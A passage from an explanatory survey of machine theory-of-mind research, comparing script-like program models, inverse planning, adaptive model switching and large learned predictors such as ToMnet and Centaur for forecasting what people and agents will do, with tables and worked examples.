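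| Whose actions | ROTE | Language model asked directly | AutoToM | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents, next ten | 52.2% | 34.0% | 20.2% | 16.7% |
| People, next ten | 32.9% | 17.6% | 15.6% | 16.7% |
| Household agents, one | 53.7% | 33.3% | 5.0% | 5.3% |

Jha and colleagues report that ROTE's advantage is up to 50%. This roughly matches its relative advantage over direct prompting on the scripted agents, where the absolute gap was 18 percentage points. With human players, the two prompted baselines were easy to beat because they did about as well as random guessing, and ROTE still mispredicted about two-thirds of the players' actions.

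AutoToM's result is weak evidence against predicting behaviour from goals and beliefs. With two of the three language models, it scored exactly 0% in all three settings. Random guesses would have been right some of the time, so AutoToM probably failed to return usable answers.

Human predictors are a better standard of comparison. Jha and colleagues showed 25 people the first 20 steps of a player's path and asked them to predict the next five actions. They describe ROTE's overall accuracy as human-level, although the people had first seen three example paths and ROTE had not. A similar comparison on the scripted agents found no significant difference between ROTE and people, but with so few predictors, there could still be a real difference in either direction.

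Results varied between tasks. ROTE did better than people on repetitive patterns such as "move up if possible, otherwise down". People did much better than ROTE at predicting a player with the goal of moving all the pink blocks to a corner. But they also did much better at predicting a clockwise patrol, a highly routine behaviour, so the difference between goals and routines can't fully explain the results. Jha and colleagues suspect that a stronger language model would write better programs. In one of their examples, the language model summarised a patrolling agent's path as random exploration with no strategy.

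The human test is also limited because the players were told to behave in a routine way. It is evidence that a short program can capture a routine despite the variation people bring to it, but it can't show how much of what people do without instructions is routine.

ROTE's programs also worked in places where it had not observed the agent. After ROTE had observed a scripted agent for 20 steps, the researchers moved the agent to a different grid and ran the same programs there with the same weights. Accuracy fell but stayed above that of every baseline. Unlike a record of positions, a program such as "go left until you reach a wall" can be used in any grid with walls. ROTE is slower than direct prompting for a single prediction because it has to write the programs first, but it can then save time by running them for as many steps as needed without calling the language model again.

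### How strict should a script be?

Jha and colleagues varied how closely the programs had to follow the format of a script. In the strictest version, the language model first listed the agent's states and the transitions between them, then turned the list into code. This version predicted the scripted agents about as well as the looser ones did. For human players, a moderate amount of structure worked best, but the differences were small. With their main language model, accuracy was 31.0% for the moderate format, 30.4% for the strictest and 29.6% for the loosest.

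In the household, where an agent can't see everything at once, the strict format scored 44.0% and the loosest 53.7% with that language model. With another language model, the strict format scored higher, but those scores were much less precise. Listing the states in advance is difficult when the agent may find something unexpected in the next room. The language model also invented states, including one in which the agent went to recharge its battery. Jha and colleagues suggest that inverse planning may suit such settings better.

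However, a looser program can contain more than a script. Three of the ten scripted agents planned shortest paths to their targets, and one of those also avoided coloured blocks as if touching them carried a penalty. A program that predicts such an agent well may have to include its goal. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) describe a programming language whose basic terms include "knows" and "wants". In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), an automated search produced short programs that fit how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors, and most of those that fit well kept track of the opponent's habits. The fact that programs predict behaviour well is therefore not evidence that goals and beliefs are dispensable. The view discussed here is more specific,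 because it holds that the program can usually leave them out.

### Leaving beliefs out until they are needed

Pöppel and Kopp (2019), in *Satisficing Mentalizing*, tested when a model can leave out beliefs. ("Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling for an option that is good enough.) They recruited 122 people online to steer a figure through six mazes, and collected 687 complete paths. Each maze had four possible exits of different colours, and the researchers varied what the players could see:

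- With *no uncertainty*, players saw the whole maze and the one exit they had to reach.
- With *destination uncertainty*, they saw the maze and all four exits, but an exit's colour stayed hidden until it came into view of the figure.
- With *path uncertainty*, they saw the exit but only the part of the maze within three squares of the figure.

These differences changed how people moved. With no uncertainty, over 83% of paths were within 20% of the shortest possible length, compared with fewer than 8% when the destination was uncertain. The effect of hiding the walls depended on the maze. Where heading straight for the exit was nearly the best route, players did almost as well as if they could see everything, but in another maze nearly all of them walked into the same dead end.

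The full model allowed for all 192 combinations of four goals, 24 beliefs about which exit was where, and two beliefs about the walls. This was still a drastic simplification, because the 260-square grid had 2²⁶⁰ possible arrangements of walls. In the model, the player either knew the maze or treated every unseen square as open. Three specialised models each fixed some of the beliefs. One assumed that the player knew both the maze and the exits, one that the player knew only the maze, and one that the player knew only the exits. All of them used noisy rationality to predict actions from goals and beliefs.

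A fifth model switched between the specialised ones. It starts with the simplest, which assumes that the player knows everything the observer knows, and adds up its surprise at each action:

$$S = \sum_t -\log P(a_t)$$

An action to which the current model gave a low probability adds a lot to $S$. When $S$ passes a threshold, initially 20, the switching model tests all three specialised models on the path so far and switches to the one that explains it best. It also raises the threshold by half, so that it doesn't repeat the test constantly.

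The table gives each model's average total surprise per path, where lower is better, and its average run time.

| Model | No uncertainty | Destination uncertain | Path uncertain | Run time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 29.1 | 48.9 | 53.1 | 33.2 |
| Player knows maze and exits | 13.8 | 75.4 | 54.6 | 1.2 |
| Player knows maze only | 33.0 | 50.9 | 63.3 | 1.5 |
| Player knows exits only | 22.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 | 1.4 |
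| Switching | 13.1 | 48.8 | 40.9 | 2.6 |

When players could see everything, the simplest model's surprisal was less than half the full model's. Those paths averaged about 48 steps, so, assuming natural logarithms, the simplest model typically gave each actual move a probability of about 0.75, compared with 0.55 for the full model. The full model did worse because it could rarely rule anything out, not because its assumptions were wrong. Until the player had seen an exit, almost any move was sensible under some combination of goal and belief, so the model spread its probability across many moves.

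The simplest model predicted poorly once its assumptions failed, with a surprise of 75.4 when players had to search for the right exit. The model specialised for that condition was the exception to the general pattern. It beat the full model on 58% of paths but did worse on average, because it lost by wider margins than it won.

The switching model had the lowest average surprise in every condition and ran about 13 times as fast as the full model. However, when destinations were uncertain, its lead over the full model was negligible. Its results also seem to overstate somewhat how accurate it would have been in live use. Pöppel and Kopp note that its total surprise is identical to that of whichever model it ends up using. The steps before a switch therefore appear to be scored on the later model's predictions, even though the earlier model's poor predictions on those steps caused the switch.

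The full model also had a disadvantage unrelated to its level of detail. It started by treating all 24 arrangements of the exits as equally likely, while the simplest model assumed the true one. A full model that initially gave most of its weight to the true arrangement would probably have closed much of the gap in the first condition, though it would still have been slow.

This experiment supports only part of the case for routines, because every model in it, even the simplest, gave the player a goal. The results favour leaving out beliefs that differ from the observer's own until the agent's behaviour requires them.

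### When the trigger changes

A script can fail when its trigger doesn't occur. Suppose the traffic light at a crossing goes dark. A script of waiting for green and then crossing predicts that a pedestrian will wait forever. A real pedestrian will look for a gap in the traffic, follow someone else across or walk to the next junction. How she behaved on past mornings, when the light worked, is little evidence of which she will choose.

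Defenders of scripts can reply that such occasions are uncommon. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) argues that fast, automatic processes produce most socially appropriate behaviour and that deliberate thought takes over relatively rarely. If so, scripts can be accurate on average but less useful for making decisions, because the most serious errors can be about rare events, as in the braking example.

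A better reply is to use the script until it stops working, then switch. Jha and colleagues themselves suggest that future systems could choose how much structure to use according to the task. How quickly a system detects that the script has failed depends on how it measures surprise. If the script gives, as before, a probability of 0.9 to the predicted action and 0.02 to each alternative, each wrong prediction adds 3.9 on Pöppel and Kopp's measure, and the system reconsiders after five or six of them. Each correct prediction adds 0.1, so about 190 correct predictions in a row would also trigger a review.

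They tried a second measure, which compares the action with the one the model thought most likely:

$$S_2(a) = \log(1 + P_{\max} - P(a))$$

Correct predictions now add nothing, and each wrong one adds 0.63. The threshold for this measure was 1.5, so the third error triggers a review. In the mazes tested, the choice of measure made little difference to how the models compared.

Three prediction errors do little harm in a maze, but a driving system's first error at the kerb may mean that a pedestrian is already in the road. The system therefore can't wait for surprising behaviour before it abandons the script. It can instead monitor the conditions that trigger the script. These are explicit in a program, so a system that finds "if the light is green" in the code can check whether the light is working before anyone moves. This won't catch a trigger that isn't in the program, such as a fire alarm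 that sends everyone into the street.

A system could also look for such gaps in advance. In *RevengeBench* (2026), a learner tries to reconstruct the program another agent uses to play a game. It writes opponents designed to provoke informative behaviour, then revises its reconstruction wherever its predictions fail. This can reveal responses that ordinary play would never bring out, though a car can't run such experiments on pedestrians.

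Switching also requires a suitable model to switch to. Pöppel and Kopp wrote all their models in advance to match three conditions they had designed. They acknowledge that a better system would notice when none of its models fits and build a new one. At the broken light, another script would help only if someone had already seen how people behave there. Otherwise the system has to work out what the pedestrian will do from where she wants to go and what she thinks the traffic will do.

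## The view that predicting new situations requires beliefs and goals

The main argument for modelling mental states is that beliefs and goals often outlast the situations in which people act on them, so a model that learns them in one situation can make predictions in another. For example, a broken traffic light changes how a pedestrian crosses the road, but she still wants to catch her bus and still thinks it leaves at 8:10. An observer who knows both can predict that at 8:09 she will accept a smaller gap in the traffic than usual, even if nobody has ever seen her at a broken light.

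The assumptions behind such a model are even more general. Chandra and colleagues compare a theory of mind to the theory of electromagnetism, which engineers can use to draw diagrams of new circuits. Similarly, an observer who assumes that people act on what they want and believe can build a model of a stranger in an unfamiliar place.

### Working backwards from an action

A planner starts with beliefs and goals and works out what to do. *Inverse planning*, which Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum set out in 2009, starts with what someone did and works out the beliefs and goals. Pöppel and Kopp give the general form, which is Bayes' rule:

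$$P(M \mid \text{actions, environment}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid M, \text{environment})\, P(M \mid \text{environment})$$

$M$ is a combination of mental states, such as a goal and a belief. The first term on the right is the probability that an agent with $M$ would act as observed, which usually comes from a model of noisy rationality. The second is the probability of $M$ before the observation. To predict the next action, the observer averages the predictions from all combinations, weighting each by the combination's updated probability.

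Suppose Anna puts biscuits in the left-hand kitchen cupboard and goes out. A household robot sees her flatmate move them to the right-hand cupboard, leaving the left one empty. When Anna returns, the robot assigns a probability of 0.8 to her wanting a biscuit and 0.2 to her wanting to open the window beside the left cupboard. It assumes a probability of 0.95 that she walks towards the place where she expects to get what she wants, and 0.05 that she walks to the other side of the kitchen.

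A model that includes only goals treats Anna as if she knew everything the robot knows. It gives a probability of 0.77 that she will go right. She goes left, and the model has to explain this by changing its estimate of her goal:

$$P(\text{biscuit} \mid \text{left}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.95} \approx 0.17$$

It now expects her to open the window.

A model that includes beliefs also considers that Anna was out when the biscuits moved. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.9 that she thinks they are still on the left, and 0.1 that her flatmate has told her. If she wants a biscuit, she then goes left with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. The probability that she will go left for either reason is 0.88, and when she does, the probability that she wants a biscuit hardly changes:

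$$P(\text{biscuit} \mid \text{left}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.86}{0.8 \times 0.86 + 0.2 \times 0.95} \approx 0.78$$

This model predicts that she will open the empty cupboard and then try the other one, so the robot could save her the search by telling her where the biscuits are. If the biscuits are in plain view on the table tomorrow, the model will predict that she goes to the table, even though the robot has never seen her do that.

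The example assumes that the robot already has the figure of 0.9. Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, object that inverse planning generally takes beliefs as given and does not explain how people form them. In their popcorn example, Sam sees a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She will believe the label if it is all she has to go on, but not if a friend she trusts has already told her to ignore it because the bag contains popcorn. She sees the same label both times, so a model of what she can see isn't enough to predict what she believes. Gurney and Marsella propose working out a person's beliefs from what she has been told or shown, in what order, and how far she trusts each source. They suggest that inverse planning could then use those beliefs to infer her goals.

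### A merge that depends on influence

Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), measured how much these assumptions help a machine that has to act. They simulated a three-lane road on which an automated car in the middle lane approaches two trucks blocking the middle and right lanes. Another driver is behind the car, in the middle or left lane. He will slow down and make room if the car moves into the left lane ahead of him, but the car loses time if it waits for him to pass. The car therefore has to predict how he would react to a move it hasn't yet made.

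This "human" driver was a program that planned five steps ahead. It tried to make progress while avoiding other cars, the edges of the lane and the road, and harsh steering or acceleration. It also knew the car's plan in advance, which Swamy and colleagues admit amounts to mind reading. They compared three ways for the car to learn:

- A theory-of-mind model assumed that the driver was maximising a weighted sum of those same considerations, and estimated the weights from his driving. In the first experiment, all of its assumptions were correct.
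- A *black-box model*, meaning a predictor fitted to behaviour with no built-in assumption about goals or beliefs, used a neural network. It predicted the driver's plan from both vehicles' recent movements and the car's own plan.
- Model-free learning made no predictions about the driver. It found out by trial and error which actions earned the car more reward.

Before the test, both kinds of driver model learned from recordings of the driver alone on the road. The theory-of-mind model put some weight on avoiding collisions, so it predicted that he would respond if a car moved in front of him, and its car could plan to merge ahead of him. The neural network had no examples of him reacting to other cars. It predicted almost no response, and its car let him pass.

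More data helped the black-box model only if it came from the right situations. Neither recordings of the driver near a car travelling at constant speed nor recordings of the car's own attempts brought any improvement. The model did not predict that the driver would make room, so the car never cut in firmly enough to produce data showing that he would. Swamy and colleagues then trained the model on data from a car that was already merging optimally. It matched the theory-of-mind model's performance using about ten times as much data, although they also describe its car as waiting on average for the driver to pass. Such data would not normally be available before the problem was solved, but they suggest that recordings of people merging in front of one another might serve instead.

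Model-free learning needed several orders of magnitude more data and still performed much worse. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the other methods could use the equations of motion to plan ahead.

The theory-of-mind model also succeeded partly because of the weights it started with. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that it could have got stuck like the black-box models if those weights had been different and its data had contained no examples of influence.

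### When a wrong prediction leads to a better plan

Swamy and colleagues next created eight versions of the driver that made the theory-of-mind model *misspecified*, meaning that its assumptions ruled out how he behaved. One version couldn't see cars in his blind spots, another planned one step ahead instead of five, and a third swerved away as soon as the automated car angled towards his lane. A fourth had weaker controls, a fifth disliked having a car in his blind spot, and a sixth cared more about distance in front than at the side. The seventh stopped in panic when a car came close behind, and the eighth was aggressive and tried to stay in front of the automated car.

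With little data, the theory-of-mind model did better than the black-box model against all of them. With more data, the black-box model caught up in most cases but never overtook the theory-of-mind model, even though the latter still made wrong predictions. Those errors happened to offset a weakness in the car's planner, which looked only a few steps ahead.

Suppose that merging in front of the aggressive driver gives the car a reward of −3 over the steps its planner considers and 8 afterwards, while waiting gives 0. With an accurate prediction, the planner counts only the −3, so the car waits. The theory-of-mind model wrongly predicts that the driver will slow down a lot, which raises the estimated reward for merging to 1, so the car merges and receives a total of 5. A planner that looked further ahead would merge with either prediction.

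These numbers are invented, but Swamy and colleagues found the same mechanism with the aggressive driver, where a less accurate predictive model led to better decisions. This result doesn't justify preferring wrong models, because the same errors could make a short-sighted planner worse in another task, and on a real road a driver who brakes less than predicted is dangerous.

They also tested how well the models transferred by training them on the original driver and then using them with the altered ones. The theory-of-mind model generally did better. Its car earned even more with the driver who planned one step ahead, the one with weaker controls and the one who panicked than with the original driver, because all three drove more slowly and were easier to merge in front of. The black-box model predicted these three drivers poorly. Both models performed as well as before with two drivers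 who behaved much like the original. These results support the claim that goals carry over to new situations, but the task favoured any model that kept predicting that the driver would make room.

In an earlier version of the task, the car came up behind the driver and tried to get him to move aside. Most wrong predictions still led to the correct plan, so Swamy and colleagues designed the merge to make the correct plan depend on the driver's response. They expect black-box models with enough data of the right kind to do better on average than theory-of-mind models.

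### Recordings of real drivers

Later studies used recordings of real people, which can test predictions of their behaviour but not a system's influence on it. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) describes an attempt to fit a similar goal-based model to 5,581 lane changes that drones had filmed on German motorways. In the model, each driver aimed to keep a preferred speed, stay in lane, stay on the road and avoid collisions. The fitting procedure found no set of weights for these aims in 2,302 of the lane changes (41%).

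In nearly all of these failures, the procedure seems to have been moving toward rewarding drivers for departing from their preferred speed. The researchers could not know that speed, so they used each driver's highest recorded speed. This may often have been a bad estimate, because recordings averaged about 14 seconds. They also left out all lane changes to the right. German drivers must return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and none of the four aims would make the model do so. A goal-based model can be used in new situations only if it includes the goals that matter there.

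Adding a goal that people really have can improve a model's fit. In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a model of real drivers was less accurate without their concern about slowing other people down.

*Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic* (Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) makes the most direct comparison with black-box models. Schumann and colleagues adapted the road-user model by Markkula and colleagues, which includes theory of mind, to predict whether a driver would pull out in front of another car. Their data came from a real roundabout and two driving-simulator studies. The adapted model matched or beat established data-driven predictors on several datasets, although it used only the positions and speeds of two vehicles. To predict a full path, however, it relied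 on a neural network to turn its output into a trajectory.

They also compared simulating the second driver's reasoning with assuming that this driver would keep a constant speed. In 88 comparisons on ordinary cases, the simulation was significantly better in 7% and worse in 2%. On a test set of the most surprising decisions, such as pulling out into very small gaps, it was better in 7% and worse in 22%. The constant-speed assumption was more reliable in the cases where safety matters most, and it took less computation.

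### Adding mental states when the answer is uncertain

In most of these studies, a person decided in advance which mental states to include. Zhining Zhang, Chuanyang Jin and colleagues designed *AutoToM* in 2025 to make that choice automatically. It answers questions about people in stories and videos, such as what someone believes or is trying to find.

A language model first extracts the events and puts them in order. It then proposes the smallest set of mental states that could answer the question, using only the most recent time step. For each mental state it suggests a few possible values and estimates the probabilities needed for Bayes' rule, and the system drops values that look very unlikely. The system scores the resulting model $M$ on the question $q$:

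$$U(M, q) = -H(P(q \mid X)) - \alpha |M|$$

$X$ is the observed evidence and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when one answer is certain. $|M|$ is the number of mental states in the model, and $\alpha$ is the penalty for each one, set at 0.02. If the score is above −0.693, the system gives its answer. Otherwise it adds whichever mental state improves the score most: a goal, a belief, an observation or a belief about someone else's mind. If the score is still too low, it includes one earlier time step and tries again.

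One question is whether Kavya, a florist, believes that some roses are fresh. She sees them when they are fresh, a monkey damages them without her knowing, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. The first model includes only what she observed and what she believes, and gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Its entropy of 0.693 and penalty of 0.04 give it a score of −0.733, which is too low, so the system adds her goal of making a beautiful bouquet and her action of using the roses. The probability that she thinks they are fresh rises to 0.97 and the score to −0.195, so the system stops.

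The threshold is low. The entropy of a coin toss is 0.693, so when there are two possible answers, a model with three mental states only needs to give one of them a probability of about 0.67. The score also measures confidence rather than correctness, which can lead to a wrong answer in Anna's case. When the question is what she wants, the goal-only model gives a fairly high probability to her wanting to open the window and scores −0.48. The model that includes her false belief gives its answer a lower probability and has a higher penalty, so it scores −0.56. A system that started with the goal-only model would accept the wrong answer without considering her beliefs.

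In the original experiments from February 2025, the system nevertheless averaged 80.9% accuracy on five sets of test questions, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o, the language model it was built on. Models that the researchers specified by hand scored 82.7%. The table shows the effect of changing how the system chose the level of detail.

| Version | Accuracy | Thousands of tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
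| Full system | 80.9% | 11.3 |
| Never adds mental states | 76.9% | 11.0 |
| Always uses the same goal-and-belief model | 72.0% | 15.0 |
| Uses only the last time step | 68.7% | 7.2 |
| Uses every time step | 78.0% | 21.6 |

Using every time step took nearly twice as much computation and lowered accuracy. Using one fixed model for every question lowered accuracy more overall. On questions about how several people understood one another, the fixed model scored 50.8%, compared with 81.4% for the full system. It did better than the full system, 79.8% to 75.5%, on questions about a person searching a home, which suited that model.

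Most of these questions are about a mental state that the story already determines, so high accuracy on them doesn't show that the system can predict what people will do next. The system predicted actions very poorly in the comparison with ROTE, though probably because it failed to return usable answers.

The comparison with GPT-4o is also old. The version of *AutoToM* published at the end of 2025 also outperformed large reasoning models, but language models have improved a lot since. On a test that counts a scenario only if every answer about it is correct, GPT-4 scored 12.3 in 2023. According to *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and two other recent models scored above 60, while people scored 87.5.

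### Deciding whether to model a mind at all

Other researchers have also tried to automate the choice of how much detail to include. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025), a language model reads a description of the situation and writes a new agent model for it. The agent model includes only the mental states that seem relevant, but it always assumes that people's beliefs fit what they have seen and that they act efficiently.

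*A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes a rule for deciding when modeling another party's mind is worth the effort. The system computes a weighted sum of how much one party knows that the other doesn't, how hard the problem is to solve by other means, and how much the two differ in sophistication. It starts to model the other party's mind only if the sum passes a threshold, and a second threshold determines whether it relies on the result.

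Gurney and Marsella use a similar rule to decide how deep to go. Their system tries out possible accounts of what the other person believes and gives each a score $f$ between 0 and 1 for how well it explains the person's behaviour. One way to combine these scores into an overall confidence is

$$C = 1 - \prod_j (1 - f_j)$$

Two accounts that score 0.6 and 0.5 give a confidence of 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A further level of reasoning is not worthwhile once the expected gain in confidence is smaller than the effort it takes. Gurney and Marsella note that if several accounts fit well, high confidence means only that the behaviour makes sense, and the best-scoring account may still be wrong. They use a program to show that the rules are consistent, and leave it to later experiments to test whether people think this way.

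In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026), an observer looks for an amulet held by one of several wizards, and can watch another agent whose movements may reveal which one has it. The observer loses 1 point for each step spent watching, 3 for each step moved and 5 for approaching a wizard. For each possible combination of the other agent's goal and beliefs, the model calculates how many more steps of watching would identify the right wizard. If two wizards are equally likely and each is two steps away, choosing the wrong one first wastes at least 11 points. Guessing therefore wastes at least 5.5 points on average, so it is worth watching for up to five more steps if that would settle the question. This ties the choice of detail more closely to its value for the decision, because the observer gathers information about the agent's mind only when doing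 so saves more points than it uses.

### Each extra variable multiplies the work

The main practical objection to these models is the amount of computation they need. An exact calculation has to cover every combination of mental states. Ten variables with four possible values each have 4¹⁰ combinations, or just over a million, and each additional variable of this kind multiplies that number by four. This exponential growth is why Pöppel and Kopp's full model of maze players was so much slower than their simpler ones. Approximate methods can use a sample of the combinations, but Pöppel and Kopp note that such methods would speed up the simpler models too.

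*AutoToM* reduces computation by discarding unlikely values early. Without this step, it used 53% more tokens and was no more accurate. It also can't try every possible model, because there are 30 ways to combine its variables at each time step, or 27,000 over three steps. Adding one variable at a time avoids that search but can miss two variables that help only in combination. Discarding values is also risky when the language model misjudges how likely they are, which Zhang and colleagues report can happen when several possibilities are similar.

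### People who plan only so far

Another objection is that people aren't noisily rational. The standard formula assumes that a person knows the value of each option and occasionally picks a worse one. But people often don't work out the consequences of their options, and then they make many mistakes in a row.

Suppose a woman who can see a whole maze walks six steps into a dead end on her way to the exit. If each wrong step is an independent mistake with probability 0.05, the probability of all six is 0.05⁶, or about 1 in 64 million. A model that makes this assumption will infer that she isn't heading for the exit. But she may have looked only far enough ahead to see that the corridor led in the right direction. If the chance of that is 0.2 and she then follows her plan with probability 0.95 at each step, the probability of the six steps is 0.2 × 0.95⁶, or about 0.15. A single failure to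 look ahead then explains all six steps, so the exit remains a likely goal.

In 2020, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built this idea into a method called Sequential Inverse Plan Search, which the amulet study uses to infer goals and beliefs. The method models an agent that searches for a plan up to some limit, carries out what it has found and searches again. A short search also takes less computing time to simulate than a complete one. The observer keeps a limited set of hypotheses about the agent and updates them after each action.

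Limited planning answers much of the objection about rationality, but it adds another unknown, how far ahead the person looks. It also makes some behaviour harder to interpret, which is a problem for any system that tries to learn people's wishes from what they do. Anna may have gone to the empty cupboard because she thought the biscuits were there, or her flatmate may have told her about the move and she went to the usual place without thinking. Both explanations predict that she will try the other cupboard next, so the robot can't distinguish them by watching her search. It would have to see where she goes tomorrow, when she certainly knows where the biscuits are.

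## The view that enough behavioural data makes hand-built detail unnecessary

Most of the models described so far could represent only what a designer had put into them. The model of German motorway drivers had no rule about returning to the right-hand lane, and it could not have learned one from any amount of recorded driving. The alternative is to fit a flexible model to the behaviour of many agents, so that the distinctions it makes depend on the data rather than on a designer. Training should lead the model to pick up on an agent's goal, habits or field of view if they help to predict its actions, and the model can ignore them otherwise.

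The simplest version is behaviour cloning, one of the methods that Jha and colleagues compared with ROTE. It trains a neural network to copy recorded actions by reducing the negative log-likelihood:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log P(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is a situation, $a_i$ is the action the agent took in it, and $N$ is the number of recorded actions. A lower $L$ means better predictions, and $e^{-L}$ is the probability that the model typically gave to the actual action. Giving two options equal probability results in an $L$ of 0.69 and a typical probability of 0.5.

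A behavioural cloning network that sees only the current situation learns the average of everyone in its training data. If half of all drivers always turn left at a junction and the other half always turn right, it gives each turn a probability of 0.5, even for a driver who has turned left there twenty times. To predict that driver more accurately, it needs the driver's history and a way of using it.

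### Recognising an agent from a few observations

In 2018, Rabinowitz and colleagues built a network called ToMnet that learns how to use such a history. It has three parts, which they trained together on simulated agents moving around small grids. A *character network* turns each of an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers and adds the lists together. A *mental-state network* summarises what the agent has done so far in the current episode. A *prediction network* combines both summaries with the current state of the grid to predict the agent's next action, which object it will take and which squares it will visit. Nobody specifies which numbers should stand for a goal or a belief.

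How much a few observations reveal depends on how the population varies. In the simplest test, each agent ignored its surroundings and chose among five actions with its own fixed probabilities. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew these probabilities from a distribution with a setting $\alpha$. A low $\alpha$ produces agents that nearly always repeat one action, and a high $\alpha$ produces less predictable ones. After $n$ observations, of which $n_a$ were action $a$, the best estimate is

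$$P(a) = \frac{\alpha + n_a}{5\alpha + n}$$

Before any observation, the predicted probability of each action is 0.2. With $\alpha$ = 0.01, seeing an action once raises its probability to 0.96. With $\alpha$ = 3, one observation raises it to only 0.25, and five identical observations raise it to 0.40. ToMnet was given neither the formula nor $\alpha$, but it learned to make nearly the same predictions for each population. Its predictions were less accurate for a population it had not been trained on. When trained on a mix of the two kinds of agent, it learned to distinguish them.

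ToMnet made a similar inference about goals. In another test, most agents would cross the grid for a favourite object, but a fifth of the agents incurred such a large penalty for each step that they generally took the nearest object. After one episode in which an agent walked past nearer objects to reach an orange one, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the orange object again from anywhere on the grid. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take the nearest one again.

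Rabinowitz and colleagues measured what each part of ToMnet contributed using three kinds of agent that had learned by trial and error. Some were blind, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. The table gives the loss on agents that were not in ToMnet's training data.

| Networks included | Next action | Object taken | Squares visited |
|---|---|---|---|
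| Neither | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| Mental-state only | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| Character only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

With both networks, ToMnet typically gave the actual next action a probability of 0.48, compared with 0.33 with neither. The character network accounted for most of the improvement, especially in predicting which object the agent would take, which depends on a stable preference. But when the researchers substituted a different agent's character summary, the loss for the next action rose to 1.69. That is worse than having no summary and slightly worse than guessing evenly among the five actions (1.61), so a system that has learned to rely on individual detail can be badly misled by the wrong agent's profile.

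ToMnet also predicted behaviour based on false beliefs. In some episodes, the objects swapped places while an agent was too far away to see it. The agent kept heading to where it had last seen its favourite object, and ToMnet, which was given the whole grid, largely predicted this, even when its training data contained no swaps. Rabinowitz and colleagues attribute this to the data, which came from competent agents with limited sight, and not to any special feature of the network. This weakens the argument that a designer has to build beliefs into a model. However, to make ToMnet output an agent's beliefs, they had to train it on records of the agents' own beliefs, which nobody has for people.

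ToMnet split the agents without memory into those that followed walls on the left and those that followed them on the right, a distinction its designers had missed. It barely separated agents that could see seven squares across from those that could see nine, either because their past behaviour gave little sign of the difference or because making the distinction had little benefit. Pynadath and Marsella's bully had to solve every candidate model before merging any, whereas ToMnet formed its groups during training. But these groups serve prediction in general rather than any particular decision.

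These experiments used grids of 121 squares and programs that could generate as much behaviour as training required, but human behaviour is harder to collect.

### Ten million human choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected behavioural data from published psychology experiments. Their dataset, Psych-101, has 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They rewrote each experiment as text, with the instructions followed by everything the participant saw and chose. They then built Centaur by adapting Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict the choices. They kept the original model's parameters fixed and trained a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of its size. Training took about five days on a single processor.

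The comparison was with specialised *cognitive models*, which psychologists build for one kind of task. An example is a learning rule that raises the estimated value of a slot machine after the player wins and lowers it after the player loses. The table gives the loss for the main tests.

| What was new | Centaur | Llama without the training | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
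| The cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| The number of slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| The whole subject (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

When predicting new people in familiar experiments, Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one. It typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of 0.64, compared with 0.57 for the cognitive models. In the test with the new cover story, participants rode magic carpets instead of the spaceships used in the training data, but the task had the same structure.

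Psych-101 already had slot-machine experiments with two machines and others with more than three, so the test with three lay within the range that Centaur had seen. This weakens what looks like the most impressive case of transfer, where the cognitive model did little better than guessing among the three machines (a loss of 1.10). The logical reasoning test had nothing similar in the training data, and training on human choices still helped, but the predictions were poor. A loss of 1.65 means a typical probability of 0.19 for the answer a person gave. The questions came from a law school admission test that normally offers five answers, and if these did too, an even guess would have scored slightly better.

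Centaur's margin over the cognitive models also depends on how Binz and colleagues compared them. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that psychologists usually fit a cognitive model to one person's earlier choices and test it on the same person's later ones. Binz and colleagues instead tested the cognitive models on people whose choices had not been used to fit them. Centaur was also tested on new people, but its input included each participant's earlier choices, and it can adjust to them in ways that a fixed learning rule can't.

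### What Centaur can predict without the task

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu tested how much of Centaur's success comes from those earlier choices by separating them from the task description. Centaur still beat the cognitive models when the text contained no psychological task, and in other tasks it did worse than the cognitive models when the history of choices was missing. Xie and Zhu conclude that Centaur may have learned a shortcut based on patterns such as a tendency to repeat or alternate choices.

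*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) describes a harsher version of the test, on the four tasks where Centaur had fitted people best. Researchers at Zhejiang University changed the text in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the account of what happened. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks.
- They removed everything except the letters that participants had chosen. Centaur beat the cognitive models on two of the four.
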